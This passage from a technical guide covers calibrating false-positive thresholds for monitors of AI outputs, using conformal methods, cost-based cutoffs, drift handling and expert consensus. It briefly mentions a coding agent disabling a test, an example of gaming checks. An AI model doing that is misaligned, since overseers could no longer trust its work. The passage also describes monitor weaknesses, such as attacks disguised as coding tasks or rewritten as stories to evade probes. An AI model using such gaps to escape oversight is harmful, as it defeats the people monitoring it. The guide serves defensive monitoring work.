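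Setting *c* too high does not reduce detection but can greatly increase the FPR. In tests where the true share was 10% to 40%, overstating it by at most one percentage point raised detection by 1 to 5 points and the FPR by 1 to 34 points.

The method also needs a clean sample that represents normal traffic, so it can't correct for a narrow one. If the sample lacks harmless coding tasks, the subtraction attributes their high scores to anomalies. Anomalies then seem to score higher than they do, so the threshold ends up too high. With *c* at 2%, a gap of one percentage point between the clean sample and real normal traffic changes the estimated miss rate by 49 points. Liu and colleagues also assume that future anomalies come from the same distribution as those in the sample, and say that the guarantee makes no sense against an adversary, who can change tactics.

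### Reweighting the calibration sample

Often the operator knows that the calibration sample contains every kind of task seen in deployment, but in the wrong proportions. Weighting the sample corrects the proportions without labels for harm. Each calibration case gets a weight *w* equal to its kind's share of deployment cases divided by its kind's share of the sample. This method assumes covariate shift, meaning that the proportions of the kinds have changed but normal cases of each kind still have the same distribution of scores.

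Tibshirani and colleagues extended conformal prediction to weighted cases in 2019, and Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, apply the method to anomaly detection. A new output with score *s* and weight *w*₀ has the p-value

*p*(*s*) = (*w*₀ + total weight of calibration scores ≥ *s*) / (*w*₀ + total weight of all calibration scores)

The monitor flags the output if this value is at most α. With equal weights, the formula reduces to the ordinary conformal p-value. Including *w*₀ is equivalent to adding the new case to the sample with an infinite score. Without *w*₀, the guarantee would no longer hold. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives an example with ten equally weighted cases and a 10% target, where the average FPR would be 2/11, or about 18%.

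Suppose the operator has 1,000 independent calibration outputs, of which 50 come from agent tasks and 950 from chats, while half of deployment is agent tasks. Each agent output gets a weight of 0.5/0.05, or 10, and each chat a weight of 0.5/0.95, or 0.53. The effective sample size, a standard measure of how much information survives weighting, is

*n*_eff = (Σ*w*ᵢ)² / Σ*w*ᵢ² = 1,000² / 5,263 ≈ 190

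The sample now has an effective size of about 190 equally weighted cases, because 50 of its outputs carry half the total weight. With a 1% target, the monitor would flag a new agent output only if it scored higher than all 1,000 calibration outputs, since its own weight alone gives it a p-value of 10/1,010, or 0.99%. A new chat would have to score higher than all 50 agent outputs but only 932 of the 950 chats.

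Even an effective sample size of 190 can understate the uncertainty in the threshold's FPR, because it depends only on the weights and not on whether the heavily weighted cases are near the threshold. If agent tasks produce all the highest scores, the top 1% of deployment is the top 2% of agent tasks, which is just one of the 50 in the sample. By Pournaderi's large-sample formula, the FPR would then be about as uncertain as with 100 equally weighted cases.

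When deployment differs from the calibration data in ways that are hard to list, the operator can estimate the weights by training a classifier to distinguish calibration cases from deployment cases. A calibration case that looks like deployment gets a high weight. Hennhöfer and Preisach do this and then clip the weights at their 5th and 95th percentiles, so that a few extreme values don't dominate. But clipping can undo the correction. If agent tasks were 4% of the calibration sample, and the operator took the percentiles from that sample, clipping would reduce their weight to that of a chat.

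Weighting cannot correct for a kind of output that is missing from the sample. If none of the 1,000 outputs were agent tasks, the required weight would be 0.5 divided by zero. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* gives the formal requirement that anything that can occur in deployment must have a positive probability of occurring in the calibration data. The problem may be hard to notice when a classifier is used, because it may give large but finite weights to the chats that most resemble agent tasks, and the resulting threshold will look valid.

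When the requirement holds, weighting can work well. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* gives an example with a clear shift in which weighting restored control of the share of flags that were false, at a 10% target. Hennhöfer and Preisach's experiments show that weighting can also reduce detection. On a breast-cancer dataset with 178 training cases, the unweighted procedure caught 28% of anomalies and the weighted one caught none. On the three datasets with more than 1,000 training cases, weighting lowered detection by at most 1.4 percentage points. The researchers split each dataset at random, so there was little mismatch to correct, and the tests measure the loss in detection better than the benefits of weighting.

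The researchers recommend replacing the weighted ranks with a smooth curve fitted to the weighted scores. This caught 35% of anomalies on the breast-cancer data, and the share of false flags stayed within their tolerance on all but one dataset. But the curve has no finite-sample guarantee, and with few cases it extrapolates beyond the highest score, much like a fitted tail.

### Separate thresholds for different groups

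Weighting controls the FPR over all deployment traffic, but the false alarms can still all come from one group. In the example above, a 1% rate overall could mean flagging 2% of harmless agent outputs and no harmless chats. Giving each group its own calibration sample and threshold controls the rate within each group. The thresholds also remain valid when the mix of groups changes, for example if agent tasks grow from half of deployment to three-quarters.

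Bista and colleagues didn't test group-specific thresholds as a method, but they did compare thresholds from the same source of legitimate email with thresholds from a different one. Their two sources were Enron, a collection of company emails, and SpamAssassin. With a 1% target, the FPRs were:

| Classifier | Test emails | Calibrated on the other source | Calibrated on the same source |
|---|---|---|---|
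| BERT | SpamAssassin | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | Enron | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o | SpamAssassin | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SpamAssassin | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Enron | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Matching the source removed both clear overruns. The remaining 1.1% is about nine of 801 emails, and the target allowed eight. GPT-4o's threshold for SpamAssassin became less strict, which would let it catch more phishing. Claude's results didn't change, perhaps because its coarse scores allow few distinct thresholds.

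Splitting the sample by group leaves fewer cases for setting each threshold. The 950 chats are enough for a 1% FPR target, but with 50 agent outputs, the lowest average FPR an operator can guarantee is 1/51, or about 2%, and the lowest FPR they can guarantee with 95% confidence is 5.8%. To be 95% confident that all ten thresholds meet a 1% target at once, an operator with ten groups needs 528 normal cases per group, or 5,280 in total, if the 5% chance of error is divided equally among the groups.

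The easiest remedy is to decide in advance how many cases to collect from each group. If the operator had collected 500 chats and 500 agent outputs instead of 950 and 50, the same 1,000 cases would have been enough for a 1% FPR target with 95% confidence in each group separately. If more cases aren't available, the operator can accept a higher FPR for the small group or merge it with a group whose normal outputs score similarly. They should use earlier data to decide which groups to merge, because deciding after seeing which threshold looks best weakens the guarantee. Using a higher-scoring group's threshold for the small group keeps false alarms down but may miss most of the small group's harmful outputs.

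The monitor also has to assign each output to a group before it applies a threshold. If coding tasks get a more lenient threshold and users can make any request look like a coding task, an attacker will do so. Groups based on facts that the operator controls, such as which product generated the output, are safer than groups based on the text.

### Following change over time

Operators often pool several months of outputs, shuffle them, calibrate on one half and test on the other. Both halves then contain outputs from every week, so the test will look good even if scores vary a lot from week to week. But the threshold will be applied to future weeks, which neither half contains. For example, in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) found that thresholds fixed on early weeks raised false alarms in 12% of later normal weeks, against a nominal 1%.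 Calibrating on whole past weeks worked better.

An operator can find the threshold that would have given a 1% FPR in each past week and adopt the highest. If weeks are exchangeable, the chance that next week needs a higher threshold is at most 1 in (number of past weeks + 1). With 19 past weeks, the operator can be 95% confident that next week's FPR will be at most 1%. Because the worst week on record sets the threshold, it will be stricter than necessary most of the time. The method fails if scores rise steadily, because each new week then tends to need the highest threshold yet.

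Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, deals with trends by adjusting the threshold after every case. The monitor keeps a working target α*ₜ*, uses it to set the current threshold, and updates it by

α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + γ(α − *e*ₜ)

where *e*ₜ is 1 if the monitor has just flagged a normal output and 0 if it has let one pass. The step size γ controls how fast the threshold moves. With α and γ both at 1%, each false alarm lowers the working target by 0.99 percentage points and makes the monitor stricter. Each normal output that passes raises it by 0.01 points. The two balance when there are 99 passes for every false alarm, so the long-run FPR approaches 1% however the scores change. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, and the rate can be far from 1% for a while after a sudden change.

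The update requires someone to determine whether each flagged output was normal. If reviewers can't keep up and the system treats every flag as a false alarm, it will hold the total flag rate at 1% even if harmful outputs become more common. If they slowly grow to 5% of traffic, the threshold will rise to keep flags at 1%, so the monitor can catch at most a fifth of them, and the flag rate won't show the increase. Axelsson described the same weakness in detectors that keep learning, but here it can occur even when the detector is fixed, because the threshold adapts to the drift.

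A rolling calibration window also has this problem if its cases are unlabelled. The operator can limit the damage by running an older threshold, based on a checked sample, alongside the adaptive one. Reviewers can then check a random selection of the outputs that the older threshold flags. They will find many harmless outputs if normal scores have risen, and harmful ones if those have become more common.

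### Declining to set a threshold

Sometimes none of these corrections gives a usable threshold, and it is better not to automate flagging. Bista and colleagues would reject a scoring model if meeting the target FPR means missing too many harmful cases. They apply this criterion to GPT-4o's single-run scores, because the conformal rule caught only 56% of malicious emails when using them. Breaking ties at random raised that to 80% with an FPR of 1.1%, but 17% of decisions then depended on the random draw, so the same email could get a different result if it were checked again.

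A monitor can also leave individual cases for a person to decide. *Risk-Based Thresholding for Reliable Anomaly Detection in Concentrated Solar Power Plants* (Estievenart, Patra and Ben Taieb, 2025) describes a system that uses infrared images to look for faults in solar receivers, the tower-top units that absorb concentrated sunlight. The system labels an image normal if its score is at or below a lower threshold and anomalous if it is at or above an upper one, and leaves anything in between to an expert.

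The researchers choose the pair of thresholds with a procedure based on Learn then Test. They list many candidate pairs and, for each, use labelled calibration images to test the hypothesis that its risk, such as the false-positive rate, exceeds a limit. They divide the allowed chance of error by the number of pairs tested, and keep the pairs for which they can reject the hypothesis at that stricter level. They then pick the remaining pair with the lowest sum of false-positive rate, miss rate and share of images left to experts. If no pair passes, they set the thresholds to minus and plus infinity, and the system refers every image to an expert.

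Testing many pairs takes more data. With a 1% limit on the FPR and a 10% chance of error, a pair that raises no false alarms in calibration can pass with 230 normal cases if it is the only one tested, but it needs 917 if the operator tests 1,000 pairs.

Estievenart and colleagues set a 10% limit on the FPR, with a 10% chance of error, and applied the thresholds to five months of data from one plant and six from another. The FPR stayed under control at both, and the system referred few images to experts. These results from real operations are encouraging, but the formal guarantee is weaker than it appears because the researchers calibrated on the same images they had used to decide when to stop training the detector. The images were also only one to five minutes apart, so successive ones were probably far from independent.

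When a system refers some images to an expert, a low false positive rate (FPR) can be misleading, because normal images that are referred don't count as false positives. Referring every image gives an FPR of zero and the largest possible workload for the experts. An operator who adopts two thresholds for an AI monitor should therefore limit referrals and false flags together.

The solar plants also show that adding data from elsewhere may not fix a threshold. A detector trained at one plant performed worse at the other, and training on both plants was no better than training only on the plant where the detector would be used. For a new AI product with no comparable history, Bista and colleagues advise having people review everything at first and collecting at least 1,000 legitimate examples before relying on a threshold. Nobody can review a million outputs a day, so an operator following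 this advice would have to start with a release small enough for reviewers to read every output.

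## Setting the threshold by its link to harmful outcomes

An operator can link the threshold to outcomes by labeling a set of outputs, estimating what share is harmful at each score, and flagging an output when the expected harm from letting it pass outweighs the expected burden of a needless flag. A percentile threshold doesn't measure whether an output is risky enough to review.

### From costs to a cutoff

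Let *p* be the probability that an output with a given score is harmful, *c*_FN the cost of missing a harmful output and *c*_FP the cost of flagging a normal one. Letting the output pass costs *p* × *c*_FN on average, and flagging it costs (1 − *p*) × *c*_FP. Flagging is cheaper when

*p* > *c*_FP / (*c*_FP + *c*_FN)

As in the earlier customer-service example, this assumes that a review always prevents the harm and that only needless reviews have a downside. In the running example, suppose one missed harm is as bad as 200 needless reviews. The operator should then flag any output whose risk of harm is above 1/201, or about 0.5%.

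To turn this risk into a score, the operator needs the likelihood ratio *L*(*s*), which is how many times more common a score *s* is among harmful outputs than among normal ones. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an output is harmful are the base-rate odds multiplied by *L*(*s*). With base rate *b*, the rule becomes

*L*(*s*) > [(1 − *b*)/*b*] × (*c*_FP/*c*_FN)

When 1 in 10,000 outputs is harmful, the right-hand side is 9,999/200, or about 50. If the likelihood ratio rises with the score, the threshold is the score at which that ratio reaches about 50.

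The choice of threshold should depend on the risk of an output that just crosses it, not the average risk of all flagged outputs. In the earlier example with two bell curves, where harmful scores are three standard deviations above normal ones, a threshold with a 1% FPR catches 75% of harmful outputs. About 0.7% of its flags are correct, which is above the 0.5% cutoff. But an output that just crosses this threshold has a likelihood ratio of 12 and a risk of about 0.12%, which is too low to justify a review. The operator would do better to raise the threshold from 2.33 to 2.80, where the likelihood ratio is 50. Detection would fall to 58%, but the combined daily loss from needless reviews and missed harm would fall from the equivalent of about 15,000 reviews to 11,000.

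*Choosing the most appropriate cut-point for continuous variables* applies similar reasoning to medicine. Doctors need a test that misses few patients when a disease is dangerous and progresses quickly, even if the test gives many false positives. If the treatment is risky, they need a test whose positive results are usually right.

### Correcting the base rate

Test sets for monitors often contain as many harmful cases as normal ones. An operator who estimates risk on such a set without correcting for the base rate will set the threshold far too low. The odds of harm in the test set are 1 instead of 1/9,999, so a likelihood ratio of 1/200 seems to justify a flag. With the bell curves above, the threshold would be −0.27, which is below the average normal score, and the monitor would flag 60% of normal outputs, or about 605,000 a day.

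The correction is simple if the operator knows the base rate in deployment:

deployment odds = test-set odds × [*b*/(1 − *b*)] / [*b*_test/(1 − *b*_test)]

If a classifier fitted to a balanced set gives an output a 50% chance of being harmful, the corrected risk is 0.01%. The classifier's estimate has to be about 98% for the corrected risk to reach 1/201.

Medical researchers also face the problem of setting cutoffs from unrepresentative data. *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* (2025) lists as a limitation its assumption that half of the people tested are ill, and notes that most of the earlier studies it followed also used groups of equal size.

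The threshold depends heavily on the base rate, which the operator may know only roughly. In this table, the true rate is 1 in 10,000 in every row, but the operator sets the threshold using the rate in the first column.

| Assumed base rate | Likelihood ratio required | FPR | Detection rate | Daily cost, in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 2.1% | 83% | 24,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 0.25% | 58% | 11,000 |
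| 1 in 100,000 | 500 | 0.02% | 28% | 14,500 |

With no monitor, the 100 harmful outputs would cause a daily loss equivalent to 20,000 reviews. An operator who overestimates the base rate tenfold therefore does worse than one with no monitor.

An operator can estimate the base rate from the share of outputs flagged. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* applies to antibody tests, subtracts the FPR from the flag rate and divides the result by the detection rate minus the FPR. The formula works well for common conditions but badly for rare ones. In the running example, the monitor flags 1.008% of outputs and its true FPR is 1%. If the operator believes the FPR is 0.9%, the formula gives a base rate nearly 14 times too high. If they believe it is 1.1%, the estimate is negative.

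The correction also assumes that the test set and deployment differ only in their proportions of harmful and normal cases, so that scores within each group have the same distribution in both.

### Youden's index and a fixed false-positive rate

Many studies maximise Youden's index, the detection rate minus the FPR, instead of deciding how bad a missed harm is relative to a needless review. The index gives a percentage point of detection the same weight as a percentage point of FPR. In the running example, one point of detection is a single harmful output, while one point of FPR is 9,999 normal outputs. Maximising the index therefore gives the best threshold only if missing one harmful output is as bad as 9,999 needless reviews.

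The operator can also fix the FPR and accept the resulting detection rate. For a single detector, the threshold that catches the most harm at a 1% FPR is the percentile threshold. Harmful cases then help the operator compare detectors but don't affect the threshold. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* takes this approach, setting cutoffs for FPRs of 5% and 0.5% before measuring how many positive samples each one catches.

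For the two bell curves, with a missed harm costing 200 reviews, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | FPR | Detection rate | Daily cost, in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0% | 0% | 20,000 |
| Cost-based cutoff | 0.25% | 58% | 11,000 |
| Fixed FPR | 1% | 75% | 15,000 |
| Youden's index | 6.7% | 93% | 68,000 |
| Cost-based cutoff with the base rate left at one half | 60% | over 99.9% | 605,000 |

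A fixed FPR also implies a judgment about how bad a missed harm is relative to a review. Here, a 1% FPR would be the best choice if missing one harm were as bad as doing about 840 reviews. An operator who finds that figure far too high or too low has a reason to change the target FPR.

### How Google DeepMind set thresholds for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect prompts asking its Gemini model for help with cyberattacks. The researchers chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions. They explain that attacks are very rare and that they almost never want to flag ordinary users, but that occasionally flagging a harmless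 security question is acceptable.

The weights combine how harmful each error is with how often it can occur. Only two of them affected the threshold, because the validation data contained only short ordinary prompts and short attacks. One percentage point of false positives on ordinary prompts counted as much as ten points of missed attacks, which corresponds to a required likelihood ratio of 10. If 1 prompt in 10,000 were an attack, these weights would treat one missed attack as being as harmful as about 1,000 false flags. If 1 in 1,000 were an attack, the equivalent would be about 100 false flags. The weight of 2 for security questions affected only the overall error that the researchers reported on test data.

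At first, missed attacks had a weight of 1. The researchers raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many attacks, and they published results for both versions. For the probe they selected for further experiments, the error rates were:

| Test data | Error measured | Weight of 1 for missed attacks | Weight of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts | Flagged | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Short harmless security questions | Flagged | 2.0% | 6.7% |
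| Very long harmless prompts | Flagged | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Short attacks | Missed | 17% | 9% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Missed | 39% | 26% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories to avoid detection | Missed | 70% | 42% |

The weights also influenced which of 100 training runs the researchers kept, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference. Still, the table shows roughly how much the choice of weights matters. Kramár and colleagues also tried setting hard limits on the FPR, but found the results confusing because the metric jumped at the limits.

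The researchers deliberately used different kinds of data for validation and testing. The ordinary prompts in the validation set were unrelated to coding, while those in the test set were all about coding. The test set also included harmless prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens, although the researchers had set the thresholds using short prompts. Testing this way reflects deployment more realistically than testing on more data like the validation set would.

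Some thresholds failed badly on the long prompts. One probe, which adds up the highest scores in a prompt, flagged 1.1% of short ordinary prompts but 82% of long harmless ones. Another, which averages its score over the whole prompt, missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones, probably because a brief harmful request has little effect on the average of a long text. The selected probe, which takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, missed only 3% of long attacks.

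The researchers got their lowest error by sending the 8% or so of prompts with middling probe scores to a language model for a second check, although the uncertainty was large. A cheap second check can also justify a much lower risk threshold, because *c*_FP falls when a false flag uses a fraction of a cent of computation instead of several minutes of a reviewer's time.

### Harmful cases that are too few or too easy

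Setting a threshold by its link to harmful outcomes requires representative examples of both harmful and normal outputs, and harmful ones are usually harder to find. If a monitor catches 16 of 20 known harmful outputs, its measured detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%.

Finding the right threshold takes even more data, because only cases with scores near it show whether the likelihood ratio there is 50. Suppose an operator has 100 harmful outputs and 10,000 normal ones drawn from the two bell curves. Only about 8 harmful and 16 normal outputs would score within 0.1 of the correct threshold. A likelihood ratio estimated from these 24 could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

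Skew doesn't change these numbers if the operator looks at the same ranks, but it spreads the tail cases over a wider range of scores. An operator who divides the scale into equal steps may find no harmful cases in the steps that matter. Fitting a smooth risk curve avoids empty steps but, as with the Box–Cox transform, a good overall fit is little evidence of a good fit in the tail. For example, if the scores are lognormal, a logistic risk curve may fit the log scores perfectly but not the raw scores.

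The harmful examples may also be much more blatant than the harm that occurs in deployment. Suppose harmful test cases score an average of four standard deviations above normal outputs, while real harmful outputs score only two above. The cost-based threshold from the test set is 2.98, almost the same as the correct one of 2.96, but it catches 85% of harmful outputs in testing and only 16% in deployment. A threshold set to catch 95% of the test cases would catch only 36% of real ones.

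Medical decision limits have a similar weakness. Coskun points out that results from patients vary more than those from healthy people because patients differ in disease severity, treatment and how their bodies respond. He warns against using hospital records to set decision limits without first filtering the records carefully.

### Harmless look-alikes

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested probes on harmful and harmless requests about the same subject. He trained the probes on five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using harmful requests from AdvBench and ordinary instructions from Alpaca. He set each threshold to catch about 95% of a separate set of AdvBench requests.

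The probes ranked new requests almost perfectly (AUROC 0.996 to 0.999) when the harmful ones came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous. The thresholds flagged at most 1.2% of the XSTest prompts. Schwarz then tested 70 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic and in similar wording. AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860, and the thresholds flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

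Moving the threshold didn't solve the problem. Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the pairs and tested them on the others. The balanced error (the average of the miss rate and the FPR) was still between 23% and 33%, compared with 50% for guessing. The harmful request scored higher than its own harmless twin in 83% to 93% of pairs, but scores also varied between pairs. A harmless question on one topic could score higher than a harmful request on another, so no single threshold could separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

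Schwarz also trained classifiers directly on matched pairs for three models. These did much better, with a balanced error of only 4% to 11% on other pairs. The models' activations therefore contained the information needed to tell the requests apart, but the original probes didn't use it. One likely reason is that their training data were too easy. Classifiers that used only words or short strings of letters reached an AUROC of 0.976 to 0.987 on the original task, but did little better than chance on the pairs.

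Other probes trained on the same broad data made the opposite error, blocking at most 21% of harmless twins but catching only 20% to 67% of harmful requests. More varied training data seemed to help. Probes fitted to a collection covering 43 categories of harmful and harmless requests caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests and blocked 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. Schwarz also changed how these probes read the activations, so the improvement may not be due to the data alone.

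Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed them himself. An automatic judge matched 94% of his labels for individual requests, but agreed only 72% of the time that the two requests in a pair had the same form. The pairs are also much harder to separate than ordinary traffic, so results on them don't show how often a deployed monitor would block legitimate users. But the results add to the evidence from Anthropic's chemistry tests that a threshold suited to general prompts can work poorly for specialists.

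### Why the best cutoff looks better than it is

When researchers choose a cutoff because it performed best on a sample, part of its success is usually luck. *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection* (Leeflang, Moons and colleagues, 2008) measured this effect in simulations of medical tests. When a test's true detection rate and true-negative rate were both 84%, choosing the cutoff with the highest Youden's index made both look like about 90% in samples of 40 people and 86% in samples of 200. The shape of the score distribution made little difference. Smoothing the data or assuming a particular distribution reduced the bias, but these methods did worse when their assumptions were wrong.

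In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) found a similar bias in real data. They pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants, about 10% of whom had major depression, and treated the participants as a whole population. The best cutoff for this population by Youden's index was 8 on the questionnaire's 0-to-27 scale. They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sample sizes and found the best cutoff in each sample.

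| Sample size | Range of best cutoffs | Samples whose best cutoff was 8 | Average overestimate of the detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 to 21 | 17% | 6.4 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 5 to 11 | 33% | 1.8 percentage points |

The average error in the true-negative rate was less than one percentage point at every sample size. Levis and colleagues think the error in the detection rate was larger because there were far fewer people with depression than without it, and because most people without it had low scores. A sample of 100 contained about 10 people with depression, so a cutoff that happened to catch one more of them raised the detection rate by about ten percentage points.

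Using a cutoff of 8 in every sample, instead of choosing a new one for each, nearly eliminated the bias. An operator can get the same benefit by choosing a threshold on one set of cases and measuring its performance on another, as Schwarz did.

These results also suggest caution about setting a separate threshold for each product or type of user. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires, in which 76% of the studies found a best cutoff that differed from the standard one, and 40% of those recommended using the new cutoff for their own population. Many of the differences could be due to chance. If an operator finds that the best threshold is 0.7 for coding tasks and 0.8 for chats, but has only 20 harmful cases of each, that difference may well be due to chance too.

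### When reviewers see only flagged outputs

Operators often learn whether an output was harmful only when the monitor flags it and somebody reviews it. Estimates based on these reviews are subject to verification bias. In the running example, reviewers check the 10,079 flagged outputs and find 80 harmful ones. Nobody checks the other 989,921, so the 20 harmful outputs among them don't appear in the records. If the operator treats every unflagged output as harmless, the monitor seems to have caught every harmful output.

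An operator who keeps adjusting the threshold using only reviewed outputs will have evidence for raising it but never for lowering it. If reviewers find almost no harm among outputs that only just crossed the threshold, it is too low. Judging whether it is too high requires knowing the risk among outputs below it, which nobody has reviewed.

Checking a random sample of unflagged outputs removes the bias, but the sample must be very large to give a useful estimate of rare harm. Suppose reviewers check 5,000 unflagged outputs and find nothing harmful. By a common rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the share of harmful outputs is 3/5,000, or 0.06%. At that rate, 989,921 unflagged outputs would include about 594 missed cases. With 80 harmful outputs caught, the sample therefore can't rule out a detection rate as low as 80/(80 + 594), or 12%, although the true rate is 80%.

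The audit would probably find no harmful outputs even if the monitor worked as described, since a sample of 5,000 has only about a 10% chance of including any of the 20 missed cases. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least half of all harmful outputs, reviewers would have to check about 37,000 unflagged outputs and find none harmful. A later section covers how to run such audits routinely.

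Operators can learn more from the same number of reviews by checking more of the outputs that score just below the threshold. With the two bell curves and a 1% FPR, about four-fifths of missed harmful outputs are in the 9% of traffic directly below the threshold. A sample of 5,000 from that band would contain about nine times as many harmful outputs as an equally large sample from all unflagged traffic. To estimate the total in the band, the operator would multiply the number of harmful outputs in the sample by about 18. Some depression studies similarly interviewed everyone with a high score but only a random portion of those with low scores, and the original analysis of the pooled data used weights to correct for this.

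The operator still needs to check some low-scoring outputs. Otherwise, reviewers could miss a kind of harm that the detector doesn't recognise, however many high-scoring outputs they check.

### Does risk have a natural break?

A threshold is easiest to defend if risk is low up to some score and then rises sharply. Doctors thought they had found such a break for diabetes. *The Relationship of Fasting Glucose to Retinopathy* (Wong, Liew and colleagues, 2008) explains that the official criteria assume a blood-sugar level separates most people with retinopathy, a retinal disease that diabetes can cause, from those without it. That assumption came from three earlier studies, which were significantly limited in their ability to detect retinopathy.

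Liew and Wong (2008), in *Fasting Glucose and Retinopathy as a Diabetes Diagnosis*, report that they looked for the break in three larger groups, two from Australia and one from the United States, with over 11,000 people in total, and found no uniform threshold. The standard cutoff of 7.0 mmol/L also distinguished poorly between people with and without retinopathy, and Healio (2008) quotes the researchers' view that the diagnostic criteria might need reassessment. Jonas, Xu and colleagues similarly found that the relation between blood sugar and retinopathy appeared to be continuous among 3,251 people in the Beijing Eye Study.

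Other studies did find a break in risk. *Thresholds of various glycemic measures for diagnosing diabetes* divided 2,681 people in Japan into ten groups by blood sugar. Retinopathy became much more common above the ninth group, whose fasting levels were 6.2 to 6.8 mmol/L, close to the official cutoff. However, only 52 people had retinopathy, an average of about five per group, so the study can show that risk rises steeply at high levels but not exactly where the rise starts.

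*The Association of Retinopathy and Plasma Glucose and HbA1c* also reports threshold effects in a random sample of a Chinese population. Yet 15% of the people with retinopathy had normal blood sugar, and the official criteria missed many cases. Lowering the cutoff enough to include the people with normal blood sugar would mean diagnosing them with diabetes, which makes little sense if something else caused their retinopathy.

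If risk rises smoothly with the score, without a natural break, the operator can still flag outputs whose risk exceeds 0.5%, but the threshold depends more on how many reviews they decide a missed harm is worth. In the example with two bell curves, valuing a missed harm at 100 reviews gives an FPR of 0.12% and a detection rate of 49%, while valuing it at 400 reviews gives 0.50% and 67%. If risk instead jumped from nearly zero to 10% at a particular score, all these values would give the same threshold.

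An operator can therefore learn from outcome data how much harm each threshold would prevent and how many false flags it would cause, but someone still has to decide how to weigh the two, which is the subject of the next section. Two doctors who commented on the diabetes study, Mohamed and Evans, faced a similar decision. Quoted in Medical News Today, they suggested relying less on one universal cutoff and more on scores that combine blood sugar with other risk factors. But because patients would still want to know whether they had diabetes, the doctors recommended keeping the existing cutoff until something better was available.

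## Setting the threshold by expert consensus

A threshold set by consensus may be an inherited convention, an estimate that a panel of experts reached through a structured procedure, or an organisation's decision about how much risk to tolerate. Keeping the diabetes cutoff because doctors and patients already rely on it is an example of the first, and such a convention may have neither evidence nor a deliberate decision behind it. Data can test a panel's estimate, but an organisation's risk tolerance is a value judgement, so data can show only whether the threshold keeps risk within that tolerance.

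### Inherited conventions

The most familiar conventions are false-positive rates of 5% and 1%. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *GATE AI*, use 1% to evaluate a commercial detector of jailbreaks and other malicious prompts. They call the figure a deployment choice and say that users start to ignore or bypass a detector when false alarms exceed roughly that rate, but they cite no study. One percentage seems unlikely to mark that point for everyone, because a 1% rate means 10 false flags a day for an assistant with 1,000 normal daily outputs and 10,000 in the running example, which has a million.

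Another convention concerns the population stability index (PSI), which banks use to check whether the people applying for credit have changed. Operators can use it to compare calibration scores with deployment scores. They divide the scale into bins, often ten that each hold a tenth of the calibration scores, and calculate

PSI = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ) ln(*a*ᵢ/*e*ᵢ)

where *e*ᵢ is the share of calibration scores in bin *i* and *a*ᵢ is the share of deployment scores. By convention, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large one.

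These limits don't correspond to any particular false-positive rate. If scores follow a bell curve that moves up by *d* standard deviations, the PSI with many narrow bins is about *d*². A PSI of 0.1 is then a shift of 0.32 standard deviations, which raises a 1% false-positive rate to 2.2%. A change confined to the tail can raise the rate more while barely changing the PSI. If a new kind of harmless output makes up 2% of traffic and always scores above the threshold, a 1% false-positive rate triples to 3%, but the PSI with ten equal bins is only 0.003.

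The convention also applies the same thresholds whatever the sample size. With ten bins and 100 scores in each sample, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18, so an operator could see "moderate" change when the underlying distribution has not changed. With 10,000 scores in each, the average is about 0.002.

### The Delphi method

A Delphi study collects expert opinions in repeated anonymous rounds. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) gives a typical sequence. The organisers write a report on the evidence, which the panel reviews, and turn its main findings into statements. The experts score the statements, see the panel's results, and score again until they meet a stopping rule. The aim is to let experts change their minds without pressure from a dominant colleague.

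The feedback can be detailed. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, participants rated AI risks in September 2025 and again in October. Before the second round, they saw histograms of everyone's ratings and other experts' anonymized reasons.

Organisers can end the process when the experts agree, when their answers stop changing, or after a fixed number of rounds. The definition of agreement is itself a convention. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* required at least 90% of ratings on a five-point scale to be within one point of the median, and over 60% to equal it. *Towards an Understanding of Developer Experience-Driven Transparency in Software Ecosystems* (2025) required an interquartile range of at most 1 and a standard deviation of at most 1.5. One of the studies that *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) uses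 for comparison required 75% agreement.

Suppose eight experts rate the statement "a coding agent that disables a test should always trigger a flag" as 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5. The interquartile range is at most 1 and the standard deviation is 0.76, so the ratings count as consensus under the software study's definition. They also meet the 75% rule if a rating of 4 or 5 counts as agreement. They don't count as consensus under the AI risk study's definition, because only half of them equal the median.

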